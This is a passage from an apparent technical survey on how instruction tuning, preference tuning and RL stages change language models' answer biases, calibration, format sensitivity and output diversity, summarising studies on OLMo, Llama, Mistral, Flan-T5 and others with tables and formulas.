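Tuning can weaken one bias and introduce another. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both games, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and their points depend on both choices. The prompt gives the points for actions "A" and "B" without naming the game, and specifies whether each player puts their own gain or the common gain first.

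Herr and colleagues varied the order of the labels A and B, which label marked the cooperative action, and the stated preferences. Each label marked the cooperative action half the time, so a player who reasons from the points should choose A and B equally often overall, whatever the order of the labels or the stated preference.

With an answer-only prompt, the base model mostly followed the order of the labels. The Instruct model followed label order and the stated preference about equally. Its biases were weaker on average, but the base model had shown no bias toward the stated preference.

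The paper's main results include a model labelled only "Llama-3-8B", whose behaviour matches the paper's description of the Instruct version. With answer-only prompts in the Stag Hunt, this model picked A every time when the prompt told it to put its own gain first, and half the time when the prompt told it to put the common gain first. It also picked A almost every time when A came first in the prompt, and half the time when B came first. These rates imply that the model answered B when the prompt both asked for common gain and listed B first, and answered A otherwise. It chose A 75% of the time whether or not the points were swapped between the labels.

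The model reacted to the instruction about preferences by changing letters, regardless of which letter meant cooperation. That rule gives the right action half the time, the same as chance. A base model that ignores the instruction cannot show this bias.

Herr and colleagues compared the base and Instruct models only with answer-only prompts. In their main results, asking the model labelled Llama-3-8B to reason before answering weakened its biases. The gap in its accuracy between set-ups that matched its biases and set-ups that went against them fell from 33 points to 22 in the Stag Hunt, and from 33 to 14 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A comparison that allowed reasoning might therefore give different results.

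### Human-like biases after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that tuned models mostly showed stronger versions of three human biases:

- The decoy effect is a shift towards one of two products when the seller adds a third that is clearly worse than it. The target product can be the cheaper or the more expensive of the original two.
- The certainty effect is a preference for a sure prize over a risky one with a higher expected value. For example, many people take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.
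- Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

The score is the share of target answers when the prompt contains the biasing element minus the share when it does not. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values are in the same direction as the human bias. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, so a positive score means the model judges arguments more accurately when believability points to the right answer than when the arguments use made-up words.

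| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
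| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

DaVinci is the base GPT-3 model. The paper treats DaVinci-002 as its instruction-tuned version and DaVinci-003 as a version with both instruction tuning and RLHF. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had only instruction tuning. Certainty and belief scores are higher after tuning in all three families, but the rise in certainty from T5 to Flan-T5 is not statistically significant. The decoy results are mixed.

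A base model can score low without choosing sensibly. Itzhak and colleagues note that DaVinci picked the last option almost every time in the decoy task. Because they used every order of the options, a model that always picks the last one would choose the target in half of the two-option questions and a third of the three-option questions, for a score of 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. DaVinci's scores were −0.15 and −0.17. In the certainty task, where both versions have two options, the same habit would give a score of exactly 0. Likewise, a model that called every argument valid would have belief scores of 0. Among the GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also had higher belief scores. In these cases, tuning may have replaced a crude answer bias with answers that depend on the content, including content that misleads people.

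Itzhak and colleagues gave the Mistral base model a few examples that showed only the form of the task, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. The base model could evidently show the effect without tuning, once the prompt made the task clear. The other base models' scores stayed low with such examples, so this explanation does not cover every model family.

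The comparison between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 comes closest to isolating the effect of RLHF. All five scores rise, with the largest increase in the certainty effect. Itzhak and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF amplifies biases. They also say that DaVinci and DaVinci-002 may differ in more than instruction tuning, because the exact details are not public. The same doubt applies to DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. The results for Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct at least show that such biases can grow without preference tuning.

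### What a comparison of released models cannot separate

Anyone choosing between two released models can use these results directly. The tuned model's performance usually varies less under small template edits like those of Qin and colleagues. It is harder to determine why, because the two models differ in several ways, and some studies also change the prompt or the scoring.

| Comparison | Training between the models | Prompt | Scoring |
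|---|---|---|---|
| Tjuatja and colleagues: Llama 2 and its chat models | Instruction tuning and RLHF | Same plain prompt | Sampled letters for both |
| Qin and colleagues: 15 pairs | Credited to SFT, but includes RLHF in Llama 2 | Same templates | Log-odds of the right answer for both |
| Herr and colleagues: Llama-3-8B and Instruct | Described only as instruction fine-tuning | Same answer-only scheme | Chosen label for both |
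| Itzhak and colleagues: Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | Chat template for the tuned model | Likelihood of each option for the base model, generated text for the tuned one |

Comparing a base model with its chat version does not show how much each stage of training contributed to the difference. For example, the average fall of 0.09 in the interaction score could have come from SFT lowering the score by 0.15 and preference tuning raising it by 0.06, or from preference tuning alone. Only studies that test the model after each stage can distinguish these cases.

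Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. Flan-T5's tuning data consist of standard language-processing tasks, while OpenAI's, as far as Itzhak and colleagues know, consist of requests to an assistant and its replies. A model trained on multiple-choice questions laid out much like a test's may become less sensitive to prompt format on that test without becoming less sensitive elsewhere. The examples would cause this effect, so training on them with a different algorithm might also produce it.

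No way of handling the chat template is neutral either. A plain prompt lacks the format the chat model was trained on, so some of the Llama 2 chat models' reaction to typos could come from the missing template. If each model gets its own format, as in the Mistral comparison, the prompts differ as well as the weights. Scoring can add another difference, because an answer extractor may miss a base model's correct answer. Itzhak and colleagues avoided that problem by scoring the base models on the likelihood of each option. In small-scale checks, applying their likelihood correction to the tuned models gave similar results, so the scoring probably does not explain most of the gap. The chat template could still explain part of it for Mistral, and running Mistral-Instruct with and without its template would show how much.

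## Studies that separate the stages of training

Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI has done this for its Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models. Researchers can then give the same questions to the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, and see at which stage its answers change. This locates a change much more precisely than comparing a base model with a chat model. It doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because each stage also introduces new data.

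### What changes between two checkpoints

The OLMo 2 report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), describes the data at each stage of training, including for the 7B model.

| Stage | Algorithm | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Next-token prediction | About 4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages |
| SFT | Imitation | 939,104 prompts with example responses |
| DPO | DPO | About 367,000 prompts, with pairs built from GPT-4o's ratings of responses |
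| RLVR | PPO | Maths problems from GSM8K and MATH, and prompts with checkable constraints |

The 13B OLMo 2 model also used PPO in its last stage, while the 1B and 32B models used GRPO. In every case this last stage was RLVR, so OLMo 2 has a DPO stage to study but no PPO-based preference tuning.

The stages are also less cleanly separated than their names suggest. The base model's later training data included the GSM8K training problems and FLAN, a large collection of instruction tasks. After its first RLVR run, the 13B model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model, so the developers added a run on GSM8K alone and another on MATH alone. "After RLVR" therefore means after one run for the 7B model and after three for the 13B.

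Walsh and colleagues report test scores for each stage of training. The 7B model's GSM8K score, for example, rises from 74.6 after SFT to 82.6 after DPO and 85.1 after RLVR. But they used only one prompt set-up per test, so these scores don't show how much performance varies across formats.

### One recipe, two sets of data

The 7B Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 both went through SFT, DPO and RL, but on different data, so comparing them can show how much the data matter. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt at every stage and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

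| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO appears to reduce diversity much more in the Instruct checkpoints than in the Think checkpoints, where the loss seems to come from SFT. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left for DPO to remove because its SFT data came from only two teacher models.

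The two versions are not fully parallel, because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, but this makes the contrast sharper. Think's SFT had reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's, and Instruct's SFT, on a different dataset, raised it to 62%.

Diversity and format sensitivity are different properties and may respond differently to training. The result still shows why an effect attributed to DPO in one model family may not appear in another, because the effect can depend on the preference pairs and on the model produced by the previous training stage.

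*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. It treats the base models only as a reference because they were given three worked examples to show them the task. The later checkpoints all had the same set-up, and among them many differences in layout between the two families were already pronounced after SFT. By the end of RLVR, the families differed more in their use of headers and in their opening and closing phrases, but less in how densely they used lists. The layout of answers therefore kept changing after SFT, which matters for any study that extracts answers from text.

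### A higher threshold for "yes" in Olmo 3.1

The clearest stage-by-stage evidence on answer bias comes from *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026). While a model read a sentence, the researchers either set a random share of its internal activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise to them. They then asked the model whether they had applied a perturbation, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B in random order.

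The final Olmo 3.1 32B model rarely answered "Yes" when asked whether a sentence had been disturbed, but when researchers disturbed one of two sentences, it could nearly always pick the right one. The researchers suspected that later training had taught it to deny such disturbances, so they tested the checkpoint from each stage and added control questions. Some had obvious answers, such as whether the sentence was in English, and others had answers the model could not know, such as whether a coin had landed on heads.

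- The base model answered at chance whether or not they had disturbed the sentence. It did the same on the questions without a correct answer.
- After SFT, "Yes" became more frequent as the disturbance grew stronger.
- After DPO, "Yes" became rarer. It fell even more on the questions without a correct answer, but did not change on those where "Yes" was clearly right.
- RLVR lowered the rate of "Yes" on the perturbation question a little further.

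The lower rate of "Yes" on the coin question reflects a change in answer bias, because no gain or loss of knowledge can help a model with a coin it never saw. The options were in random order, so a preference for a letter or position would not produce the drop. The model still said "Yes" where that was clearly right, so it had not learned to say "No" to everything.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the change using signal detection theory, which treats a yes/no answer as a comparison between internal evidence and a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how much the evidence differs between cases where the correct answer is yes and cases where it is no. In their reading, DPO raised the criterion without lowering sensitivity.

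This differs from the simple measure of discrimination, the gap between two rates of "Yes". Suppose a model says "Yes" to 70% of disturbed sentences and 10% of undisturbed ones. If the evidence follows a bell curve, as is usually assumed, raising the criterion by one standard deviation lowers these rates to about 32% and 1%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 31, although the evidence is as good as before. A researcher who used only that gap would wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at telling the cases apart.

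The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that the criterion rose. The researchers plotted the rates but did not calculate a sensitivity for each stage. They also tested each checkpoint over a different range of disturbances, with dropout rates of 0.06 to 0.64 after SFT and 0.26 to 0.66 after DPO, which makes sensitivity harder to compare. The different ranges can't easily explain the drop in "Yes", though, because stronger disturbances made "Yes" more frequent after SFT.

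The base model's chance-level answers are also ambiguous. They could come from guessing or from a letter habit, because the options were in random order and a model that always picked A when unsure would say "Yes" half the time. SFT may therefore have replaced either guessing or a letter habit with answers that depend on the evidence.

The experiment also does not show that the DPO loss itself makes models less likely to answer "Yes". If the preferred responses in the data avoided unsupported claims more often than the rejected ones, PPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs might have had a similar effect.

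### Recall in OLMo 2

In the OLMo 2 7B model, the largest change on a simple recall task came at SFT. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave the model a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked for the task paired with one of the names. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's hidden state.

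| Checkpoint | Recall failures per 400 |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| SFT | 58 |
| DPO | 49 |
| Final model, after RLVR | 48 |

The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The model's ranking of the possible answers also came to agree more with the probe's. So SFT made the right answer easier to read from the model's internal state, as well as teaching the model to put its answer in the expected place. However, the base model may have handled the prompt itself poorly, since a hidden state depends on the text's format as well as its content.

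The further drop from 58 failures to 49 could be due to chance. If the two sets of trials were independent, a difference of 9 in 400 would be about one standard error.

Ravulapalli and Chadha say that the comparison does not isolate any training objective. They also acknowledge that their public release omits the raw data for these four checkpoints, so outsiders can't yet check the counts. Every trial used the same kind of prompt, so the results show how well the model recalls but not how much its recall varies with format.

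They also tested intermediate checkpoints from a single RL run, which avoids the change of data between stages. The run trained an Olmo 3 7B base model on coding problems with GRPO. Over 2,400 steps, accuracy on a longer version of the recall task fell from 59% to 51%, a drop of about two standard errors with 300 trials per checkpoint. If the drop is real, this run caused it, but training on other coding problems or with another reward might not have.

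### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A model can fail to say "B" because it doubts that B is right, or because it was going to begin with "The answer is". He, Cui and colleagues separated these two kinds of uncertainty in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023). If $F$ is the format in which the model starts directly with a choice, then

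$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

The probability of an answer in a given format is the probability that the model uses that format times the probability that it gives that answer when it does. Suppose a base model begins with a letter 30% of the time, and that letter is B in 60% of those cases. The probability of B as the first token is then 18%. If training only increases how often the model begins with a letter, to 95%, the probability of B rises to 57%, even though the log-odds between B and the other letters have not changed.

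He and colleagues measure the two factors by labelling the options "(A)", "(B)" and so on. They use the probability of the opening bracket to estimate how likely the model is to use the format, and the probabilities of the letters after it to gauge the model's confidence in its answer.

They use this to study calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts the $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

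$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

Earlier work, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, had found that large base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that tuned models are overconfident. He et al. confirmed this for Llama models up to 70B. Without examples and with plain letters as labels, the base models looked underconfident because they often did not start their answers with a letter. Five worked examples fixed this and made the base models well calibrated. The same examples barely improved the calibration of the chat models, which already used the right format.

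They then tested two families stage by stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. In Alpaca-Farm, which starts from Llama 7B, confidence rose during both SFT and PPO. In Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, confidence stayed the same during SFT and jumped during DPO. The Mistral model after SFT was the only tuned model they tested that kept its base model's calibration. The two families differ in base model and data as well as algorithm, so these results can't isolate the difference between PPO and DPO. They do show that SFT doesn't always cause overconfidence, and that overconfidence can accompany both kinds of preference tuning.

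In a further experiment, He and colleagues kept the base model and the questions fixed, training Llama 7B on the artificial task of finding a given word among four options. In one DPO version, the two responses in each pair had the same letter but different layouts, with "(A)" preferred to "It's (A)". Another varied only the letter, and a third varied both. Three SFT versions likewise trained on the opening bracket only, the letter only, or both.

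The effects on MMLU depended on whether the training contrasted layouts, letters or both. Training on layout alone made the model more likely to begin with a bracket, but left its accuracy, confidence and calibration close to those of the base model given worked examples. Training on letters, or on both, made it overconfident, even though the training task, finding a word in a list, has little to do with the subjects of MMLU. DPO on letters alone had the strongest effect. That ranking might change with another learning rate or $\beta$, but the choice of algorithm can't explain the difference between layout pairs and letter pairs, because DPO produced both results.

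The experiment also suggests that tuning can change how a model lays out its answers without changing which answers it chooses. Ordinary preference data mix layout with correctness, because people tend to prefer responses that are both correct and well presented.

Overconfidence also affects measurements of format sensitivity. To recalibrate the 70B Llama 2 chat model, He and colleagues divided its logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a single number for each task, chosen to bring the chat model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. This improved calibration on every task they tried. Dividing by 2.5 on all tasks also worked fairly well, although the best value varied. Part of what tuning did to this model therefore resembles multiplying every log-odds by a constant, which never changes which answer is most likely.

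Such a change could explain why the Llama 2 chat models reacted more strongly to typos in the survey study by Tjuatja and colleagues, though those reactions came from the 7B and 13B models and the recalibration test used the 70B. Measuring both sampled answers and the single most likely answer would show how much of a change in sensitivity is only a change in confidence.

### Yes/no bias in moral dilemmas

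A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" when asked if it approves and "no" when asked if it opposes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models give the same answer to both questions far more often than people do. A shift in such a bias, like the one in Olmo 3.1, could come from a change in how the model judges the action, how much it favors the word "yes", or how much it favors the first option listed, which is often "yes".

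Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these by varying them independently. Let $d_{\mathrm{yf}}$ be the probability that a model endorses a course of action when "yes" endorses it, minus the probability when "no" does, with "yes" printed first. Let $d_{\mathrm{nf}}$ be the same difference with "no" printed first. Then

$$b_{\mathrm{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\mathrm{yf}} - d_{\mathrm{nf}}), \qquad b_{\mathrm{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\mathrm{yf}} + d_{\mathrm{nf}}),$$

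and the two add up to $d_{\mathrm{yf}}$. A second set of prompts replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. It shows whether the model still favours the affirmative verdict when no option contains the word "yes". Averaging over all these variations cancels the biases and leaves the model's stance, its actual leaning on the dilemma.

Huang applied this to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from avoiding the word "yes" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. With neutral labels, its preference for either verdict was close to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A test that only swapped "approve" for "oppose" would have rated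 Luna among the least biased models.

Reasoning did not reliably remove the biases. As Luna's reasoning effort increased, its apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, while its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Tuning could in principle cause the same kind of hidden change, so a training stage may have changed answer bias even if the result of a simple flip test stayed the same.

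Huang also models how a bias interacts with decisiveness. The probability of endorsing an action in the two versions of a question is

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance, $m$ is its susceptibility to the framing, and $s$ is smaller for a more decisive model. Take $m = 0.2$. On a question with a fairly clear stance of 0.3, lowering $s$ from 0.3 to 0.05 shrinks the gap between the two versions from 26 points to 12. On a closer question, with a stance of 0.1, the same change widens the gap from 31 points to 88. If tuning makes a model more decisive, its measured bias can therefore rise or fall with the choice of questions, even if its susceptibility is the same as before.

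The panel contains only finished models, so it can't show whether SFT, preference tuning or RL produced these biases. The same design would help explain the Olmo 3.1 result. Fornasiere and colleagues randomized the order of the options, so position can't explain the result on average, but a model that chose "No" was both picking a particular word and giving a negative verdict. Repeating the coin questions with neutral labels on the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether DPO made the model favour the word "No" or made it less willing to affirm a claim it couldn't verify.

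## Experiments that train with RL on some prompts and test on others

Researchers who train a model themselves, instead of testing published checkpoints, can choose which prompt formats it sees in training and test it on others.

Experiments that train with RL on some prompts and test on others can measure transfer to a new format, where the same question is laid out differently, or to a new task, where the question involves new rules or a new subject. A model can show one kind of transfer without the other.

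### One prompt formulation in two text games

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test with PPO. The models play two text games. In BabyAI-Text, an agent moves around a small grid with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". In TWC-Medium, it tidies a room by putting two or three household objects where they belong. The games supply the reward, so this is RL but not preference tuning.

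At each step, the prompt gives the goal, the possible actions, what the agent sees and what it carries. Aissi and colleagues wrote this information in four formats: a plain list, the same list in another order, a version with tags around each part, and a paragraph of prose.

The model does not write its move freely. It computes a probability for each possible action $a$ under prompt $p$, and the agent picks an action with probability

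$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{P(a \mid p)^{1/|a|}}{\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid p)^{1/|a'|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the action. The exponent keeps long actions from losing out merely because they are long. Every move comes from the game's list and no answer extractor is involved, so a lower score under a new prompt means that the model made worse choices. It cannot mean that a program failed to read them.

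The main models were Flan-T5, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion. The researchers repeated each 500,000-step run with five random seeds.

Before training, the Flan-T5 models succeeded in at most 45% of TWC-Medium games under any prompt formulation, and GPT-Neo in at most 20%. PPO on the plain list alone raised success with that list to above 90% for Flan-T5 and about 85% for GPT-Neo. Changing the formulation then lowered success by over 30 percentage points in the worst cases, which were switching to prose in TWC-Medium and to tags in BabyAI-Text. Training on any of the other three formulations produced the same pattern. In one game, the 780M model, trained on the list but given tagged prompts, looped between two actions four times before moving on to the right ones.

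Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, which they define as a model having significantly lower expected reward on at least one equivalent formulation than on the one it was trained on. The definition doesn't consider performance before training, when the 78M model's success already differed significantly between formulations. The 780M model is a clearer case because it did about equally well in all four formulations before training, averaging 38%, and unequally afterwards.

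But the 780M model also improved a great deal in the formulations it was not trained on. After training on the list, it averaged 83% success over the four formulations. If it scored between 90% and 100% on the list, it averaged between 77% and 81% on the other three, about twice its earlier level on them. Most of the improvement carried over to other formats even though the PPO objective does not link them, so Aissi and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning makes only superficial updates seems too strong for playing the game.

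### Training on four formulations, and the contrastive loss

Aissi and colleagues compared training on one formulation with two alternatives. One was to run PPO on all four. The other was to run PPO on the plain list alone and add a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of the same game state in different formulations. If $z_i(s)$ is the representation of state $s$ in formulation $i$, and $s'$ is a different state, the loss has the form

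$$\max\big(\|z_i(s) - z_j(s)\|^2 - \|z_i(s) - z_i(s')\|^2 + 1,\; 0\big).$$

The loss reaches zero when two formulations of the same state are closer together, by a margin of 1, than two different states in the same formulation. It uses all four formulations, but the model earns game rewards only with the list.

The researchers wrote a fifth formulation to test these models on a format that neither method had used. It has new labels, a new order and a description of the situation. The description repeats the opening of the prose formulation word for word, so the fifth formulation is not entirely new. The table gives the results for TWC-Medium.

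| Training | Mean success over four formulations, 78M / 780M | Success on the fifth, 78M / 780M / 1.3B | Similarity of one state in two formulations, 78M / 780M / 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% / 38% | Not reported | 0.38 / 0.47 / 0.55 |
| PPO on one | 80% / 83% | Not reported | 0.38 / 0.46 / 0.54 |
| PPO on all four | 88% / 87% | 77% / 80% / 66% | 0.37 / 0.47 / 0.50 |
| PPO on one, contrastive loss on four | 94% / 89% | 92% / 86% / 76% | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.94 |

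The contrastive models did better on the fifth formulation at all three sizes. The 6-point lead at 780M is about as large as the reported variation in each score, but the leads of 15 and 10 points at the other sizes are harder to attribute to chance. The table has no score on the fifth formulation for models trained on only one formulation, so it doesn't show how much training on three more helped with an unfamiliar prompt.

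The advantage was less consistent in BabyAI-Text, where the 780M model averaged 82% with the contrastive loss and 85% after PPO on all four formulations. Success also depended on which representation the contrastive loss was applied to. In one comparison, it ranged from 91% to 97% across the four formulations when the loss was applied to the representation of the first token, but from 66% to 85% when it was applied to the average over all tokens.

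Aissi and colleagues argue from cosine similarities that the models represent the formulation more than the content. Before training, two different states in the same formulation had a similarity above 0.99, far higher than one state in two formulations. PPO on all four formulations barely changed these similarities, yet it made success in TWC-Medium about equal across the four. A model can evidently make similar choices in several formats while representing them very differently. Even after contrastive training, two different states in one formulation remained more similar (0.91 to 0.99) than one state in two formulations.

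The researchers also tested transfer to new tasks, using questions about the household environment. In some, the model had to pick the object that suits an activity, such as laundry detergent for washing clothes. Accuracy on these was 49% before training, 49% after PPO on one formulation, 50% after PPO on four, and 63% with the contrastive loss. In others, the model had to count the objects in a place after a series of actions. Accuracy on these was 9% before training, 13% after PPO on one formulation, 25% after PPO on four, and 52% with the contrastive loss.

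PPO on one formulation therefore improved play in several formats but barely helped the model answer questions about the same household. Some of the contrastive gain may still be a format effect, because the games also lacked the question-and-answer layout.

### Larger and more recent models

The models in these experiments are small, and all date from 2023 or earlier. Aissi and colleagues repeated the single-formulation training in TWC-Medium on two larger models. LLaMA 7B succeeded in 90% of games with the training formulation and in 72%, 75% and 79% with the other three. Flan-T5 2.7B succeeded in 93% with the training formulation and in 89%, 84% and 74% with the others. The gaps between best and worst, 18 and 19 points, are smaller than the largest drops in the small models but still substantial. The researchers did not try the two remedies at this size because of the cost of training.

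A later result is similar but harder to interpret. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, alternated GRPO and SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model averaged 54% on six reasoning tests with the template from their main evaluation, and about 10 points less with a simpler template or none. Because the training mixed SFT and RL, either could have made the model depend on a template. Using a simpler template or none may also lower any model's score, with or without this training.

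### Logic puzzles as formulas and as stories

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, tested both format transfer and task transfer. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and later the 14B version, on logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its conditions does. In one task, the model must find values that satisfy every clause. In another, MaxSAT, no values satisfy every clause, so the model must find values that satisfy as many as possible.

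The same clause can appear in several formats:

```
Math:    x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3
DIMACS:  1 -2 3 0
Story:   Aquila wants: crunchy chocolate comet, chewy maple moon,
         crunchy ginger nebula
```

DIMACS is the standard input format for programs that solve such puzzles. The required answer is a string of ones and zeros, whatever the format of the question. The table gives accuracy for the 14B model, averaged over eight runs of the test.

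| Training | Satisfy all clauses, Math | Satisfy all clauses, Story | MaxSAT, Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| Satisfy all, Math | 70.8% | 0.6% | 17.1% |
| Satisfy all, Story | 12.0% | 11.3% | 14.2% |
| MaxSAT, Math | 41.5% | 1.3% | 46.3% |
| Satisfy all, Math and Story | 64.4% | 10.5% | 22.0% |

Training on puzzles written as formulas raised accuracy on them by 58 points but made the model worse at the same kind of puzzle in story form. Training on MaxSAT, a different task in the same notation, more than tripled accuracy on the first task. In this experiment, a shared notation helped more than a shared task. But training on the first task added only 4 points on MaxSAT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that MaxSAT may require the skills that the first, easier task needs.

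The story column probably overstates the effect of format. A model has to translate a story into logic before it can solve it, and the printed example doesn't show that "crunchy" stands for 1. DIMACS is a fairer comparison because it lists the same clauses with numbers and minus signs. Training on formulas barely helped the 7B model on DIMACS either, and the trained model's reasoning was long but faulty. Zhao and colleagues compare these failures to those of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two released reasoning models that sometimes treated a clause as if all its conditions had to hold.

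These results look much worse than those from the text games, where most of the improvement carried over. One likely reason is that the game prompts share more text across formats. A tagged prompt and a plain list describe the same fridge in the same words, whereas a formula and a story about cookies have almost no words in common. The puzzles also require the model to write out long reasoning in some notation, while the game agents only choose from a list.

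Training on both formats brought the 14B model close to the accuracy of each specialist, though it lost 6 points on formulas. Aissi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off, in which models trained on all four formulations performed more consistently than models trained on one but did not match their peak performance. Adding a format to the training set seems to improve performance in that format fairly dependably, but the improvement is little evidence of how the model will handle an unfamiliar format.

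Zhao and colleagues also gave the 14B models two outside maths tests. On DeepMind Mathematics, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 79.2% whether the model was trained on formulas or on stories. The story-trained model had not improved on formula puzzles, so better handling of formulas cannot explain its gain. A more plausible cause is something common to both runs, such as practice at reasoning step by step before answering. Scores on AIME 2024, a harder competition test, changed by no more than the variation between runs.

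### RL and the format of answers

RL also changes the format in which a model answers. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied this by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so that they knew which answer formats each model had seen. (The lead author is a different Zhao from the one who led the SATQuest work.)

The pretraining text included up to three sets of maths problems with solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in code, each set in its own style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in ordinary language. The researchers then used PPO for RLVR on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

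A 150M model trained on all three sets at first mixed their formats. Within one pass over the RL problems, it was writing almost only TinyGSM-style code, and its accuracy rose most in the same period. Switching formats can raise accuracy by itself. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model writes code 30% of the time and is right in 40% of its code answers but only 10% of its prose answers. Its overall accuracy is 19%. If RL makes it always write code, without improving its accuracy in either format, overall accuracy rises to 40%.

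RL usually moved a model to the format that was most accurate at the start, but not always. One 150M model, trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. RL moved it to the TinyGSM style, which was less common but more accurate. With eight copies, the starting mix was similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but RL moved the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 style. Its overall accuracy dropped during the switch and ended below that of the first model.

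Model size also affected which format came to dominate. The 1B model trained on all three sets settled on ordinary language, although that was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM code was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model is better at solving problems in ordinary language.

With a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model ($\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the 150M model preserved some of its original mix of answer formats, including some answers in ordinary language, and ended with similar accuracy. The chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct declined towards the end of training with the weaker penalty but stayed stable with the stronger one. This fits Dymetman's example, in which a very small $\beta$ lets a model settle on one of several correct responses. GRPO also led to convergence on one format, but training was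 less stable.

Choosing a format explains only part of the gain. After RL on GSM8K, the 1B models also improved on MATH-500, a harder set of problems outside the RL data. The model trained on all three solution sets went from 33.4% to 43.8%. A model whose only solution set was TinyGSM went from 4.8% to 9.6%, even though it had no second solution format to abandon. Some of that rise may come from tidier code within the one format, since a 150M model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also became more consistent in details such as quotation marks. On recent AIME problems, average accuracy improved little or not at all.

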